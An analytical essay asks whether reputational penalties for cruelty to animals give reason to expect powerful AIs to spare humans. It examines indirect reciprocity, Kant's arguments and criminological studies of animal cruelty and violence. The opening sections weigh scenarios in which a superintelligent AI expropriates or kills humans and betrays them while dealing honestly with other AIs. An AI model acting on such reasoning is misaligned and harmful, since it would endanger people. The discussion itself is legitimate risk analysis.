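# Whether cruelty or kindness to animals affects a person's reputation, and what that implies for how AI would treat humans

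## The question and the argument from animals to AI

People judge one another partly by how they treat animals, but unevenly. Suppose a bystander films a man beating his dog in a car park and posts the video. Neighbours who see it may stop speaking to him, and his employer may consider firing him. His colleague eats meat from factory farms every day, which over her lifetime probably accounts for much more animal suffering than the beating did. Hardly anyone thinks worse of her for it, because custom and law permit this harm.

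This unevenness matters for AI because some people hope that AIs much more powerful than humans would treat humans well to protect their reputations with each other. On this view, other powerful AIs would distrust and refuse to deal with an AI that robbed or killed humans. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) made this case in *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI. They wrote that other AIs might see seizing human possessions as a breach of property rights, and that sparing humans "can serve as a powerful trust signal to prospective collaborators".

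Nobody can yet observe a society of superhuman AIs. The nearest observable case is how humans treat animals, since humans are much stronger than the animals they keep and also judge each other's conduct. If fear of a bad reputation among other humans protected animals, that would be some reason to expect a similar fear among AIs to protect humans. If it does not, the hope that reputation will protect humans needs other support. *Epistle to the successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025), a revision of the 2023 letter, concedes that an AI might point to humanity's poor record with weaker forms of life. It replies that humanity is a work in progress and that many people have opposed factory farming, but it calls this reply inadequate.

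The advocacy group Rise for Animals described a more general form of the comparison in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), the fear that a smarter entity will treat humans as humans treat animals they consider less intelligent. The question about reputation is narrower, since it concerns only whether onlookers penalize the strong for how they treat the weak.

### Reputation and observers

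Reputation is what others believe about how a person is likely to act, to the extent that this belief changes how they treat that person. A builder has a bad reputation in this sense if people expect him to overcharge and therefore hire someone else, but not if they complain about him and hire him anyway.

An observer is a third party to a harmful act who may later deal with whoever committed it. For example, a woman who watches a man scream at a waiter is an observer if she is due to interview him for a job that afternoon.

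Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which third parties reward or shun someone for how that person treated others. For example, a farmer might lend a newcomer his tractor because he saw her help another neighbour with the hay. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes two steps: A sees B help C, and then A helps B. In direct reciprocity, C would return the favour.

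It is not obvious why A should bother. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, raise this problem and describe a simple model that partly answers it. Members of a population meet at random, one as a possible donor and the other as a possible recipient. Helping costs the donor an amount *c* and gives the recipient a larger benefit *b*. The same two players never meet twice, so a player who is refused help cannot retaliate. Each player has a score, which starts at zero, rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal. Some players help only those whose score exceeds a threshold. In simulations, cooperation can take hold, with help going to those who help others, if *c* is small enough relative to *b* and players know enough about each other's past.

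A known weakness of the model is that a player who refuses to help a low scorer lowers his own score, and so his own chance of receiving help, which makes it unclear why anyone would refuse. Milinski describes an alternative rule, called standing, that removes this problem. Under this rule, a player loses good standing by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone who has lost it.

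Scoring and standing differ in their assessment rules. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) divides a social norm into an assessment rule, which determines how a player's actions change their reputation, and an action rule, which determines how players should act towards someone with a given reputation.

Harming a hen lowers a person's reputation only if the assessment rule that observers use counts the harm. Under the standing rule, for example, some refusals to help do not lower a person's reputation. In Nowak and Sigmund's model every recipient is also a donor in other rounds, but a hen is never a donor, so *b* and *c* give nobody a reason to care what happens to her. Observers might still count the harm because they care about hens. Even if they don't, they might treat it as evidence of how the person will behave towards the observers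 themselves.

### Judging the act and judging the person

An act judgement is about how wrong an act is, for example that stealing a car is worse than stealing a bicycle. A person judgement is about how good or bad the character of the person who did it is, for example that a man who steals from his own grandmother is rotten, however little he took.

People's judgements of an act and of the person who did it usually agree, but they can differ. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier argue that people making moral evaluations often judge whether someone is a good or bad person, and much less often whether the act was right or wrong. In one of their examples, a man beats a cat, and his character seems worse than his act. Uhlmann and Zhu explain that such differences can arise because harm is a property of the act, so it should matter more when people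 judge the act, while what the act reveals about character should matter more when they judge the person. They describe this as a difference of degree, since people condemn both the act and the person when the harm is serious.

Observers have a practical reason to want information about character. When a man beats an animal, whatever disposed him to do it is presumably still there afterward, and his next tenant, employee or girlfriend will have to live with it. Uhlmann and colleagues single out integrity and empathy. Someone without integrity will break an arrangement when it suits him, and someone without empathy lacks one of the ordinary restraints on hurting people. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of helpfulness, describes how helpful acts can also reveal character, so that observers can seek out cooperative partners. A landlady choosing between two lodgers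 can use information about how they treat animals even if she dislikes animals herself.

Behaviour is diagnostic when one kind of person is much more likely to do it than another, so an observer can use it to tell which kind someone is. Handing in a lost wallet full of cash is diagnostic of honesty because few dishonest people do it, whereas paying at a supermarket checkout is not because nearly everyone does.

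A made-up example shows how big the difference can be. Suppose an observer believes that 5 per cent of people are callous, and that 20 per cent of callous people commit a certain act at some point, compared with 0.2 per cent of everyone else. On learning that a man has committed the act, the observer should raise the probability that he is callous from 5 per cent to about 84 per cent. If instead 95 per cent of callous people and 90 per cent of everyone else commit the act, the probability should rise only to about 5.3 per cent. The calculation doesn't include the amount of harm, so an observer learns almost nothing about a person from an act that almost everyone commits, even if it does enormous damage.

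According to Uhlmann and colleagues, people treat an act as more informative if it is rare or extreme, if someone decides on it quickly, or if it requires personal sacrifice. They treat it as less informative if it has several plausible motives. This is one reason bad deeds are usually more informative than good ones. A person may give to charity to impress others, whereas theft rarely has a flattering explanation.

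### The five premises

With these terms in place, the argument from animals to AI needs five premises. They call for quite different kinds of evidence.

1. *How people treat animals is connected with how they treat people.* Cruelty to animals might make a person crueller to humans, or it might be a sign of traits that were there all along. An observer could use the connection in either case. The relevant evidence comes from criminal records, surveys and studies that follow children into adulthood, and it is much stronger where researchers compare people with similar backgrounds.

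2. *Observers infer character from how someone treats animals.* Psychologists can test this by describing a person's conduct to volunteers and asking them to rate the deed and the doer separately. Observers might draw the inference even if the connection with violence to people were weak, and the person would suffer for it all the same. But a penalty that rests on a mistake is a poor thing to count on among AIs, who may be better judges.

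3. *Observers act on the inference, at a cost to the person they judge.* Opinions are weak evidence here. Better evidence is what people do: whether employers dismiss, customers leave, sponsors withdraw or friends drift off. *Helping in humans and other animals* contains a useful warning on this point. Showing that people are concerned about their reputation is not the same as showing that third parties reward those who have a good one, and only the latter is indirect reciprocity.

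4. *The cost is large enough, and falls on enough kinds of harm, to change how humans treat animals.* This is a claim about totals. Testing it means asking which harms draw a penalty, what share of all harm to animals they make up, and whether people or companies changed their conduct because of the penalty or because of law, price or taste.

5. *The same would hold for AIs that mistreat humans in front of other powerful AIs.* Nobody has direct evidence about this. What exists is game theory, whatever the behaviour of present AI systems suggests about their successors, and the analogy with animals itself.

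The first three premises can all be true while the fourth is false. A person has a selfish reason to refrain from harm only if his expected loss of reputation exceeds what he gains from the harm. That loss is roughly the chance that observers find out, times the chance that they hold it against him, times what he loses if they do. Imagine a dog breeder who saves £10,000 a year by keeping her animals in cramped sheds. Suppose that people who do this are more likely to mistreat humans. Suppose also that one customer learns of the sheds, correctly concludes that she is callous, and takes his £500 a year elsewhere. Premises 1 to 3 hold, but she is still £9,500 a year better off, so her reputation gives her no selfish reason to move the dogs.

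The size and breadth of a penalty can also vary independently. A penalty may ruin the few people who incur it yet leave most harm unpunished, because the harm is hidden or observers disregard it. Stories of people who lost everything over a cruelty video are therefore good evidence that observers act on what they infer, but rather poor evidence that reputation protects animals in general.

The fifth premise is the most sharply disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI that took what humans own probably would not worry about being thought a thief, just as a man who collects eggs from his own hen does not look like a thief to his neighbours. They see no contradiction in an AI betraying humans while dealing honestly with other AIs. They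 do not deny that reputation matters among humans. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the same supplement, they say the standard explanation of why people keep their word is that they want future deals, then point to the treaties that European colonists broke once Native American tribes could no longer resist. In the terms used above, they claim that the AIs' assessment rule would not count harm to humans.

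A similar argument relies on precedent rather than reputation. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, a writer on AI, expects that an AI considering whether to expropriate humans would reason "first they came for the humans". It would worry that if the strong may take the property of the weak, newer models could take its own property once they surpass it. This argument doesn't require any AI to judge another's character.

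In AXRP's podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host Daniel Filan also raised animals as an objection to the proposal Assadi was defending. Filan observed that by the same logic humans ought to spare pigs, for fear of what AIs might later do to humans, and that they plainly do not. Assadi agreed that they do not, but answered that most people have never thought about it, whereas AIs will know from the start that other AIs will succeed them. That is a fair reply for an argument about precedent, though Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk, and who have presumably thought about it, are not vegetarians either. The reply does not help the argument from reputation, because people who harm animals have always known that other people were around to judge them.

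## Kant's argument that cruelty to animals corrupts character

The belief that people who mistreat animals are dangerous to other people is much older than any statistics about it. Its best-known defender is the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people have no duties to animals, but that cruelty to animals is wrong because it corrupts the character of the person who is cruel.

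Kant made the argument in two works. *Lectures on Ethics* comes from notes his students took, and *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* (Camenzind, 2021) advises against relying on their exact wording because Kant never authorized them. Kant published the other version himself in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in section 17 of the part on virtue.

In his lectures, Kant imagines a dog that has served its master faithfully for years and is now too old to work. The master ought to keep it until it dies. If he shoots it, he violates no duty to the dog, because a dog cannot judge. But he damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to show to other people.

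### The argument step by step

The published version is more general. It has four steps, roughly as follows.

1. *People have duties only to people.* On Kant's account, Anna has a duty to Ben when Ben's will constrains hers. Only a being that can have duties itself can constrain her in this way, and humans are the only such beings we know from experience.

2. *Sympathy with animals helps people treat each other well.* Someone who feels for a suffering animal has a natural disposition that is also very useful in dealing with people.

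3. *Cruelty dulls this sympathy.* A man who is violent to animals gradually weakens the disposition and may lose it altogether.

4. *People owe it to themselves to preserve it.* Kant says less about this step than about the others, but he needs it. Without it, dulling one's own sympathy would be unwise rather than wrong.

It follows that a man who beats his horse breaches a duty to himself. In Kant's terms, he has a duty *regarding* the horse but no duty *to* it. *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (Broadie and Pybus, 1974) gives the example of someone who borrows a book and promises to return it undamaged. The borrower has a duty regarding the book, but he owes that duty to the lender.

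The first and least intuitive step rests on the idea that one person has a claim on another only if both recognize the authority of the same moral law. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A foreigner cannot give a Frenchwoman a reason to do something merely by citing French law, unless they share some further law, such as that everyone should obey the laws of their own country. On this view, a dog cannot make a claim because it shares no law with anyone.

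Kant's conclusion still permits a good deal of harm to animals. People may slaughter them quickly and painlessly, and may work them hard if the work is within the animals' strength. He abhors agonizing experiments done only for speculation when researchers could do without them. In the lectures he says that vivisectionists act cruelly but can justify it by their praiseworthy aim, whereas nobody can justify cruelty for sport. He also praises the philosopher Leibniz for carefully putting a tiny worm back on its leaf after studying it.

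The mechanism also seems to require contact with the animal. Müller points out that Kant's duties cover only animals that attract our sympathy or gratitude, which leaves out animals we never perceive, even when we contribute to gravely harming them. A man who buys eggs from a battery farm never encounters the hens, so it is hard to see how the purchase could dull his sympathy.

### The hardening claim and the signal claim

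Kant makes two different claims in successive sentences of the lectures. The first is that a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men", meaning that the cruelty makes him crueller to people (the hardening claim). The second is that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals, meaning that cruelty to them shows what he is already like, whether or not it changes him (the signal claim).

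Acting cruelly can change a person's character without being evidence of what it was before, as a made-up example shows. A boarding school has 200 boys, of whom 10 are callous. One summer the headmaster picks 100 boys by lot and makes them drown stray kittens every week. About 5 of the 100 were callous to begin with, and by autumn 20 are, while the other boys haven't changed. The drownings have hardened about 15 boys. But because the boys were picked by lot, a new teacher who learned on the first day of summer that a boy had been picked would have learned nothing about his character.

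Suppose instead that the headmaster asks for volunteers. Eight of the 10 callous boys and 20 of the other 190 come forward, and the drownings change nobody's character over the summer. A teacher who learns on the first day that a boy volunteered should still raise the probability that he is callous from 5 per cent to about 29 per cent.

Only the signal claim, that cruelty is evidence of how someone will treat others, is directly about reputation. The hardening claim is about what cruelty does to the person, whether or not anyone finds out. It bears on reputation indirectly, because if years of cruelty harden people, an observer who knows that a man has been cruel for years can infer that he is probably hardened.

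The claims also have different practical consequences. Stopping a boy from tormenting cats protects the people he will meet later if cruelty hardens him, but if his cruelty is only a sign of the character he already has, stopping him leaves that character unchanged and removes some of the evidence of it.

Kant may not have meant to make the hardening claim in the lectures. The line about becoming hard is from Louis Infield's translation. In Peter Heath's translation, which Svoboda quotes in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, the cruel man "is also no less hardened towards men", which describes what he is already like. Later in the lectures, Kant is plainly describing what the treatment of animals reveals about a person when he says that a master who turns out a dog or an ass that can no longer earn its keep "manifests a small mind". In section 17 of the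 published book, however, Kant speaks only of hardening.

*Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), a blog post that defends the argument, suggests that a man's treatment of his old dog might be informative because people value loyalty in each other. If he treats a dog's loyalty as worthless, others may wonder how much he values it in humans. A servant who watched his employer shoot the dog might reasonably worry about how he himself would be treated in old age.

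### Earlier versions of both claims

Both claims were old by Kant's time. Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric, tells how the Areopagus, the ancient court of Athens, condemned a boy for plucking out the eyes of quails. He uses the case as an example of a sign. The judges took the act as evidence of a vicious mind, which would make the boy a danger to many people if he grew up. Their reasoning needs only the signal claim, since they did not have to believe that blinding quails had made him any worse.

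The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas leaned towards the view that cruelty to animals hardens people. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he had to explain why the Bible forbids some cruelty to animals if animals exist for human use. One of his answers was that the prohibitions keep people from going on to be cruel to each other. Müller lists Aquinas, the Stoics, Clement of Alexandria and Maimonides among those who held that people owe their duties about animals not to the animals but to others, such as God or other humans.

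John Locke applied the hardening claim to raising children in *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693). He noticed that children often torment young birds and butterflies, and he told parents to stop this because the habit would gradually harden the children's minds towards people as well. Locke and Kant both cited the English custom of keeping butchers off juries as support.

The English artist William Hogarth popularized the story in his engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751). According to *Brutalisation Argument*, a page from the German bioethics centre DRZE, Tom Nero starts by tormenting animals and ends as a murderer, and after his execution anatomists crudely cut up his body. Kant told his students that the prints show how cruelty grows and should be an impressive lesson for children. But the same prints could depict a boy who was vicious from the start and whose victims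 changed only because he got bigger.

Baranzke (2004) reports in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* that Kant's remarks helped inspire the first animal protection laws in the German states. According to Baranzke, lawmakers drew on his warning that cruelty to animals can lead to cruelty to people, rather than on his theory of virtue.

### Two readings of Kant

Philosophers disagree about why Kant thought it wrong to dull one's sympathy. On the reading that Svoboda calls orthodox, cruelty to animals is bad only because it makes a person more likely to violate duties to other humans. On the rival reading, someone who is cruel to animals fails in a duty to be or become a morally good person, regardless of how this affects anyone else.

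Svoboda argues that the orthodox reading turns Kant's duty into advice. Kant describes a benefactor who is cold by temperament and indifferent to suffering, but who helps people because it is his duty. If such a person is possible, nobody strictly needs sympathy to treat people properly, and a man who dulls his own sympathy has only made it harder for himself to do so. Yet Kant says that people have a *duty* to refrain from cruelty to animals. In another passage from the lectures, which Korsgaard quotes at the start of *Fellow Creatures*, he says that tormenting animals is "demeaning to ourselves", which doesn't sound like advice about risk.

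Baranzke relies on where Kant put the passage, Section 17, which is in the chapters on perfect duties to oneself. A perfect duty requires or forbids particular actions, while an imperfect duty requires a person to adopt some goal and leaves some choice in how to pursue it. Baranzke argues that if Kant's reason for forbidding cruelty had been to benefit other people, he should have discussed it in the later part of the book, on duties to others.

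Svoboda and Baranzke defend slightly different views. Svoboda derives the ban on cruelty from a duty that Kant classes as imperfect, the duty to work towards one's own moral perfection. Baranzke denies that the ban is about self-improvement, because Kant discusses imperfect duties to oneself elsewhere.

The placement is good evidence that a cruel person wrongs himself, but weaker evidence about why. In section 17, Kant's reason is that cruelty wears away a disposition that is useful in relations with other people, which is what we would expect on the orthodox reading. Camenzind says that the familiar complaint about Kant's fragile psychological claims applies only to the lectures. This seems too generous, since Kant's claim in section 17 that cruelty dulls compassion is also psychological.

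### The secret torturer and the last human

Two imaginary cases help show how the readings differ. In one, a man secretly tortures kittens for fun but is always kind to people. Svoboda calls such a person a "principled anthropocentrist", someone who has trained himself to distinguish sharply between humans and everything else and sincerely regards harm to animals as morally irrelevant.

On the orthodox reading, this man has no moral reason to stop, because his hobby never makes him more likely to wrong a person. Many people will find this hard to accept. On Svoboda's own view, the man does have a reason, because anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to a living thing weakens a virtue, such as benevolence, or develops a vice. Svoboda counts harm as unnecessary if its purpose is trivial or if some reasonable and less harmful means would achieve it.

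This may not settle the case. By stipulation, the man's benevolence towards people is intact. He lacks benevolence towards kittens, which is a defect only if a good person would care about kittens. Svoboda accepts that a good person would. But then the argument depends on animal suffering being worth caring about, which is close to what Kant's critics wanted him to say.

In the other case, everyone on Earth but one man has died, and he knows it. He passes the time by setting fire to stray dogs. If only effects on other people matter, he does nothing wrong, because there is nobody left for him to treat harshly. On the rival reading, he still acts wrongly, because he still has duties to himself. This case distinguishes the two readings more clearly than the torturer's does, because nobody can object that the man's cruelty will eventually affect how he treats other people.

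Reputation restrains neither man, because nobody knows about the torturer and nobody is left to think badly of the survivor. A duty to oneself can still apply, since it doesn't depend on other people knowing what one does.

The torturer is also a problem for the signal claim. If his neighbours found the kittens, they would wrongly take him for a danger to people. A few people like him don't refute the claim, which is only that cruelty is evidence of such danger, but the evidence is weaker if many cruel people resemble him.

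### Whether the animal's own suffering counts

The oldest well-known objection to Kant's argument is that it ignores the animal itself. Arthur Schopenhauer, in an essay of 1840 that Baranzke quotes, objected that for Kant "only for practice are we to have sympathy for animals", as if they were dummies for practising kindness to humans. Schopenhauer thought that morality rests on compassion, and in *Confirmations of the Expounded Basis of Morality*, a chapter of the same essay, he argues in favour of this theory that it also protects animals, which other European moral systems had protected so poorly. The philosopher Peter Singer has since made a similar objection. He accepts that kindness to animals and kindness to people may go together, but calls it speciesist to treat this as the real reason for being kind to animals. Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species.

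Baranzke replies that Kant treats sympathy with humans in much the same way. Kant says that people have an indirect duty to cultivate compassionate feelings as a means to acting on moral principle. For him, neither a dog's pain nor a neighbour's creates an obligation by itself. Baranzke adds that, for Kant, the capacity for obligation rather than species determines who can impose a duty, and that even a human body, considered merely as a body, cannot impose one.

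This is a fair answer to the charge that Kant arbitrarily singled out animals. It is less convincing as an answer to someone who thinks the dog's pain is itself a reason not to hurt the dog. Baranzke also grants that the human neighbour has additional protection, because people owe respect to the neighbour's dignity.

Schopenhauer had another objection, which threatens the rival reading in particular. *The Basis of Morality*, an English translation of his essay, includes a chapter against duties to oneself. One of his arguments is that nobody can wrong himself, because whatever he does to himself he does willingly. If that is right, a man who dulls his own sympathy wrongs nobody, and Kant's fourth step fails. Kant mentions this argument in his discussion of suicide and answers that a person is not free to release himself from all obligation, since that would mean acting as if he needed no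 authorization to do so. Baranzke explains that Kant could not give up the idea of duties to oneself, since he thought people can recognize obligations to others only because they can place themselves under obligation.

A further worry is that concern for one's own virtue is selfish. Svoboda answers that someone who tries to be a good friend but ignores what his friend needs will fail. Likewise, a person cannot become benevolent by looking after a horse unless he comes to care how the horse is doing.

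Korsgaard is a Kantian, but she revises Kant on this point rather than defending him. Levine notes in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics* that she does not accept Kant's account of what is wrong with shooting the old dog. Müller explains Korsgaard's reasoning with the example of someone who wants a cup of coffee. This person thinks the coffee is worth getting and that others have a reason not to get in her way needlessly. She values it because it is good for her, not because she has rationally chosen it, since she must see some value in it before she chooses it. Things can also be good or bad for a dog, so to be consistent she must accept that what is good for the dog gives everyone reasons too.

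Müller doubts that Korsgaard's argument achieves as much as she hopes. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that animals have no authority to impose obligations. She thinks the moral law protects them, but that they are not among those who make it binding. Müller says this is what Kant meant by a duty *regarding* animals. Müller also questions how strong such duties are. A woman who has planted vegetables may owe it to herself to tend them until the harvest, but she should leave the garden if a neighbour needs help. If duties regarding animals rest on being consistent with one's own commitments, they too should usually give way to the claims of people. Müller does grant that Korsgaard's argument has a much wider scope than Kant's, because it covers every creature for which things can go well or badly, including those that nobody sees.

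In *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, Sebo (2005) tests Kant's view on a human case. Kant says that we must always treat humanity, by which he means rational nature, as an end and never merely as a means. But a man who loses an arm can still reason. If only rational nature counts directly, cutting off his arm against his will violates only an indirect duty, which is absurd. Sebo concludes that the ban on assault must protect something else, the wish not to be hurt, which animals also have.

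Camenzind grants that Kant was progressive for his time, and that the ban on cruelty in the published book applies even when the cruelty affects no third party. But he thinks recent defenders exaggerate how much protection the ban gives. Kant would allow a painful experiment if it served an important purpose and caused no avoidable pain. He would not ask whether the harm to the animal outweighed the benefit, because he gives the animal's interests no weight.

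Camenzind also finds a gap in the first step of the argument. Even if only beings who can have duties can impose them, it doesn't follow that all other beings are mere tools. In Kant's own political theory, women, children and servants had no part in making the law, but it still protected them.

### Why cruelty would spread from animals to people

The remaining objections are about psychology. Broadie and Pybus argue that Kant was not entitled to rely on psychology. His moral law is supposed to hold for all rational beings, but the claim that cruelty to animals makes people less sympathetic to each other is, if true, only a fact about humans. What he calls an indirect duty is then only a warning about habits with bad effects.

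This proves less than it seems to. Kant also forbids drunkenness, and the reason depends on how alcohol happens to affect human brains. A general duty to keep oneself fit for moral action can have specific consequences when combined with facts like these. But on this reply, the argument still depends on the facts. Baranzke accepts that the argument from hardening would fail if someone proved that mistreating animals had no effect on how people treat each other, which is why she wants to rest Kant's case on something else.

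Broadie and Pybus add that Kant's argument would forbid using anything at all. Kant classes animals as things, which people are supposed to use as means. If using animals as means leads people to use each other as means, then using a hammer should too. They say that Kant cannot avoid this conclusion, because the only morally relevant difference he could point to is rationality, which animals and hammers both lack.

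The best answer is that Kant objected to cruelty, not to use. He allows people to plough with oxen and to slaughter them, but he fears that people will lose their sympathy with suffering. Using a hammer gives nobody practice in ignoring pain, because a hammer does not suffer. His argument only requires that human feelings respond to this difference between oxen and hammers.

*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), a doctoral dissertation, uses this answer to argue against Kant. If people's feelings respond to an ox as though it were a person, and Kant regards that as a mistake, it would be more consistent for him to recommend learning to tell the two apart than to recommend kindness.

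The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point by asking why, if it is perfectly all right in itself to do anything at all to animals, doing it should brutalize someone who keeps the difference between animals and people clearly in mind. A man who enjoys hitting a baseball hard does not become more likely to hit people on the head, because he understands the difference between a baseball and a head. Nozick accepted that whether cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people is an empirical question, but he wondered why anyone who shares Kant's view of animals should expect it to.

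*Kant on Our Duty to Animals* contains a possible reply. A person dealing with a dog uses the same skills and habits he uses with people, such as reading its mood and noticing when it is frightened or trusts him. Nobody relates to a baseball in this way. A man who learns to disregard a dog's whimper may be learning to disregard whimpering in general, and knowing that dogs are not people may not undo the habit. This is plausible, but it is still a guess about how well people's habits distinguish one situation from another. Surgeons learn to cut into people without flinching, yet many of them still seem to comfort their children at home.

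Nozick's question is a stronger objection to the claim that cruelty to animals hardens people than to the claim that it reveals their character. Even if he is right that people who clearly distinguish animals from humans never become brutal through what they do to animals, an observer may still want to know why someone hurt an animal. A farmer who shoots an old dog because he cannot afford to feed it may reveal little about his character. But if he burns the dog because he enjoys hearing it scream, that enjoyment presumably predates the act, and his neighbours have to guess whether it is limited to dogs. The same doubt would arise about an AI that mistreated humans, and it might be greater, since an AI could perhaps separate its treatment of humans from its treatment of other AIs more reliably than people do with dogs and humans.

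## Whether people who are cruel to animals are more violent to people

Since the 1960s, psychiatrists and criminologists have mostly found that people who are cruel to animals are also more violent to people, on average. But people who are cruel to animals also steal more and commit more drug offences, and many people who hurt animals as children never become violent.

### Macdonald's triad

In 1963 the psychiatrist John Macdonald published "The Threat to Kill", a paper about 100 patients at a Colorado hospital who had threatened to kill someone. According to an article from McGill University, he mentioned only in passing that he had noticed cruelty to animals, firesetting and bedwetting in the childhoods of his most sadistic patients. Clinicians and crime writers later treated this "Macdonald triad" as a set of warning signs for murder.

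The paper could not support that use. *Not the Sum of Its Parts* (Parfitt and Alleyne, 2018) points out that Macdonald studied people who had threatened to kill, and they may differ a good deal from people who do kill. Macdonald himself acknowledged that his sample was small.

Later tests of the triad had conflicting results. Parfitt and Alleyne describe a 1966 study by Hellman and Blackman of 84 psychiatric patients, 31 of whom faced charges for violent or aggressive crimes. Of those 31, 23 had shown the triad behaviours as children, while 15 of the other 53 had shown some or all of them. But the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Firesetting as a predictor of violence* (2006) cites a 1984 study in which Heller and colleagues examined 1,935 case reports from criminal trials and failed to replicate the result. Parfitt and Alleyne conclude that any one of the three behaviours may predict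 violence, but that they rarely occur together. Bedwetting seems to be the weakest predictor, since its causes are mostly medical.

Most murderers may never have been cruel to animals. The criminologist Matt DeLisi reports in *The MacDonald Triad* that only 3.1 per cent of 636 murderers sentenced to death in California had harmed animals. The true figure is probably higher, because most childhood cruelty is never recorded. Still, having no record of cruelty to animals is not much reassurance that a person won't be violent to people.

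### Interviews with prisoners

*Childhood Cruelty Toward Animals Among Criminals and Noncriminals* (Kellert and Felthous, 1985) first reported the most influential early evidence for a link, which came from interviews with 152 men in Kansas and Connecticut. Staff at two federal prisons rated inmates' aggressiveness from 1 to 10, and the researchers mainly recruited men with very high or very low ratings. For comparison, they picked men at random from lower-middle-class neighbourhoods in Topeka and New Haven. The interviewers, who did not know the ratings, asked each man more than 440 questions, including some about 16 types of cruelty.

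The following year, Felthous and Kellert (1986), in *Violence Against Animals and People*, looked separately at substantial cruelty, which they defined as a pattern of deliberately, repeatedly and unnecessarily hurting vertebrates in ways likely to injure them seriously. The results depend heavily on how cruelty is measured.

| Group | Men | At least one cruel act in childhood | Five or more acts | Substantial cruelty |
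|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive prisoners | 32 | 69% | 25% | 50% |
| Moderately aggressive prisoners | 18 | 44% | 6% | 0% |
| Non-aggressive prisoners | 52 | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| Men who were not prisoners | 50 | 72% | 0% | 6% |

The ordinary men of Topeka and New Haven were about as likely as the most aggressive prisoners to report a single cruel act, so one act did not distinguish the two groups. Repeated cruelty was a much better indicator, since half of the aggressive prisoners had a pattern of it, compared with 6 per cent of the ordinary men.

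Even this pattern had exceptions. One non-aggressive prisoner had tied up a raccoon and thrown knives at it, among many other cruelties, but he had no history of violence against people as an adult. By comparison, one aggressive prisoner estimated that he had violently abused cats 40 to 50 times, mostly for fun.

The contrast in the table is probably larger than it would be in the general population, because the researchers chose prisoners from the two extremes. They also relied on the men's own memories. They recognized that some prisoners might exaggerate to seem tough, but they couldn't depend on relatives to check the accounts, because relatives tended to deny or play down what the men had done. The World Society for the Protection of Animals, a charity, initiated and sponsored the research. Felthous and Kellert still concluded only that childhood cruelty had some relationship to later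 violence, not that it accurately predicted it.

In 1987 Felthous and Kellert reviewed 15 studies of childhood cruelty to animals and later violence. Five of the studies found a link and ten did not, according to *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence* (Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera, 2019). In their review, *Childhood Cruelty to Animals and Later Aggression Against People* (reprinted in a 1998 collection), Felthous and Kellert attributed the disagreement to method. The studies that found a link tended to use direct interviews and look for repeated violence, whereas the others often relied on written case files or counted a single violent act.

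This explanation is plausible, since a hospital file may well omit that a patient drowned a cat when he was nine. But Felthous and Kellert offered it after seeing the results, and it favours the method they used themselves.

### Graduation and general deviance

There are two main explanations for why people who are cruel to animals might be more violent to people. The graduation hypothesis is that offenders start with violence to animals and move on to violence against people. The general deviance hypothesis is that cruelty to animals is one of many antisocial acts with shared causes, such as callousness or a violent home.

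If the graduation hypothesis is right, offenders should usually hurt animals before they hurt people, and cruelty to animals should be linked to violence in particular. Someone who has got used to an animal's screams might find it easier to stab a man, but there is no obvious reason he would find it easier to forge a cheque. If general deviance is right, cruelty to animals may come before or after violence, and people who are cruel to animals should also commit more non-violent crimes such as forgery.

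The graduation hypothesis is a version of Kant's hardening claim, whereas the general deviance hypothesis supports only his signal claim.

Arluke and colleagues tested both predictions in 1999. They matched 153 people prosecuted for animal abuse in Massachusetts with 153 others of the same age, sex and place of residence, according to *Adult-perpetrated Animal Abuse* (Alleyne and Parfitt, 2017). Matching by residence matters because poor neighbourhoods may have more of every kind of recorded crime. The abusers were 3.2 times as likely to have committed at least one other offence.

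The types of offence mostly supported general deviance, because the abusers had committed more property, drug and public disorder offences as well as more violent ones. But the gap was widest for violence. Abusers were about five times as likely as the others to have committed a violent crime, four times as likely to have committed a property crime, and three times as likely to have a record for drugs or disorderly conduct. The order of the offences counted more clearly against the graduation hypothesis, since animal abuse was no more likely to come before the other offences than after them.

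Criminal records are a poor guide to which came first, though, because they only show when someone was first caught. A man prosecuted at 31 for beating a dog may have been drowning kittens at 8. Even evidence that cruelty to animals came first would not prove that it led to violence against people. A small boy can overpower a cat years before he can overpower a man, so a person who was violent from the start would often hurt animals first.

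Specificity is easier to test, and Walters did so in 2013 with two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera summarize both. The first covered 14 studies and found that violent offenders were more likely than non-violent offenders to have been cruel to animals. This is consistent with the graduation hypothesis, but the comparison did not control for other possible differences, such as violent offenders having worse childhoods, longer criminal records and more callous personalities.

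In the second meta-analysis, Walters used a smaller set of studies and found that cruelty to animals correlated as strongly with non-violent offending as with violent offending. The studies varied a lot, so the estimate is rough. But if cruelty to animals mainly taught people to be violent, it should have correlated more strongly with violent offending.

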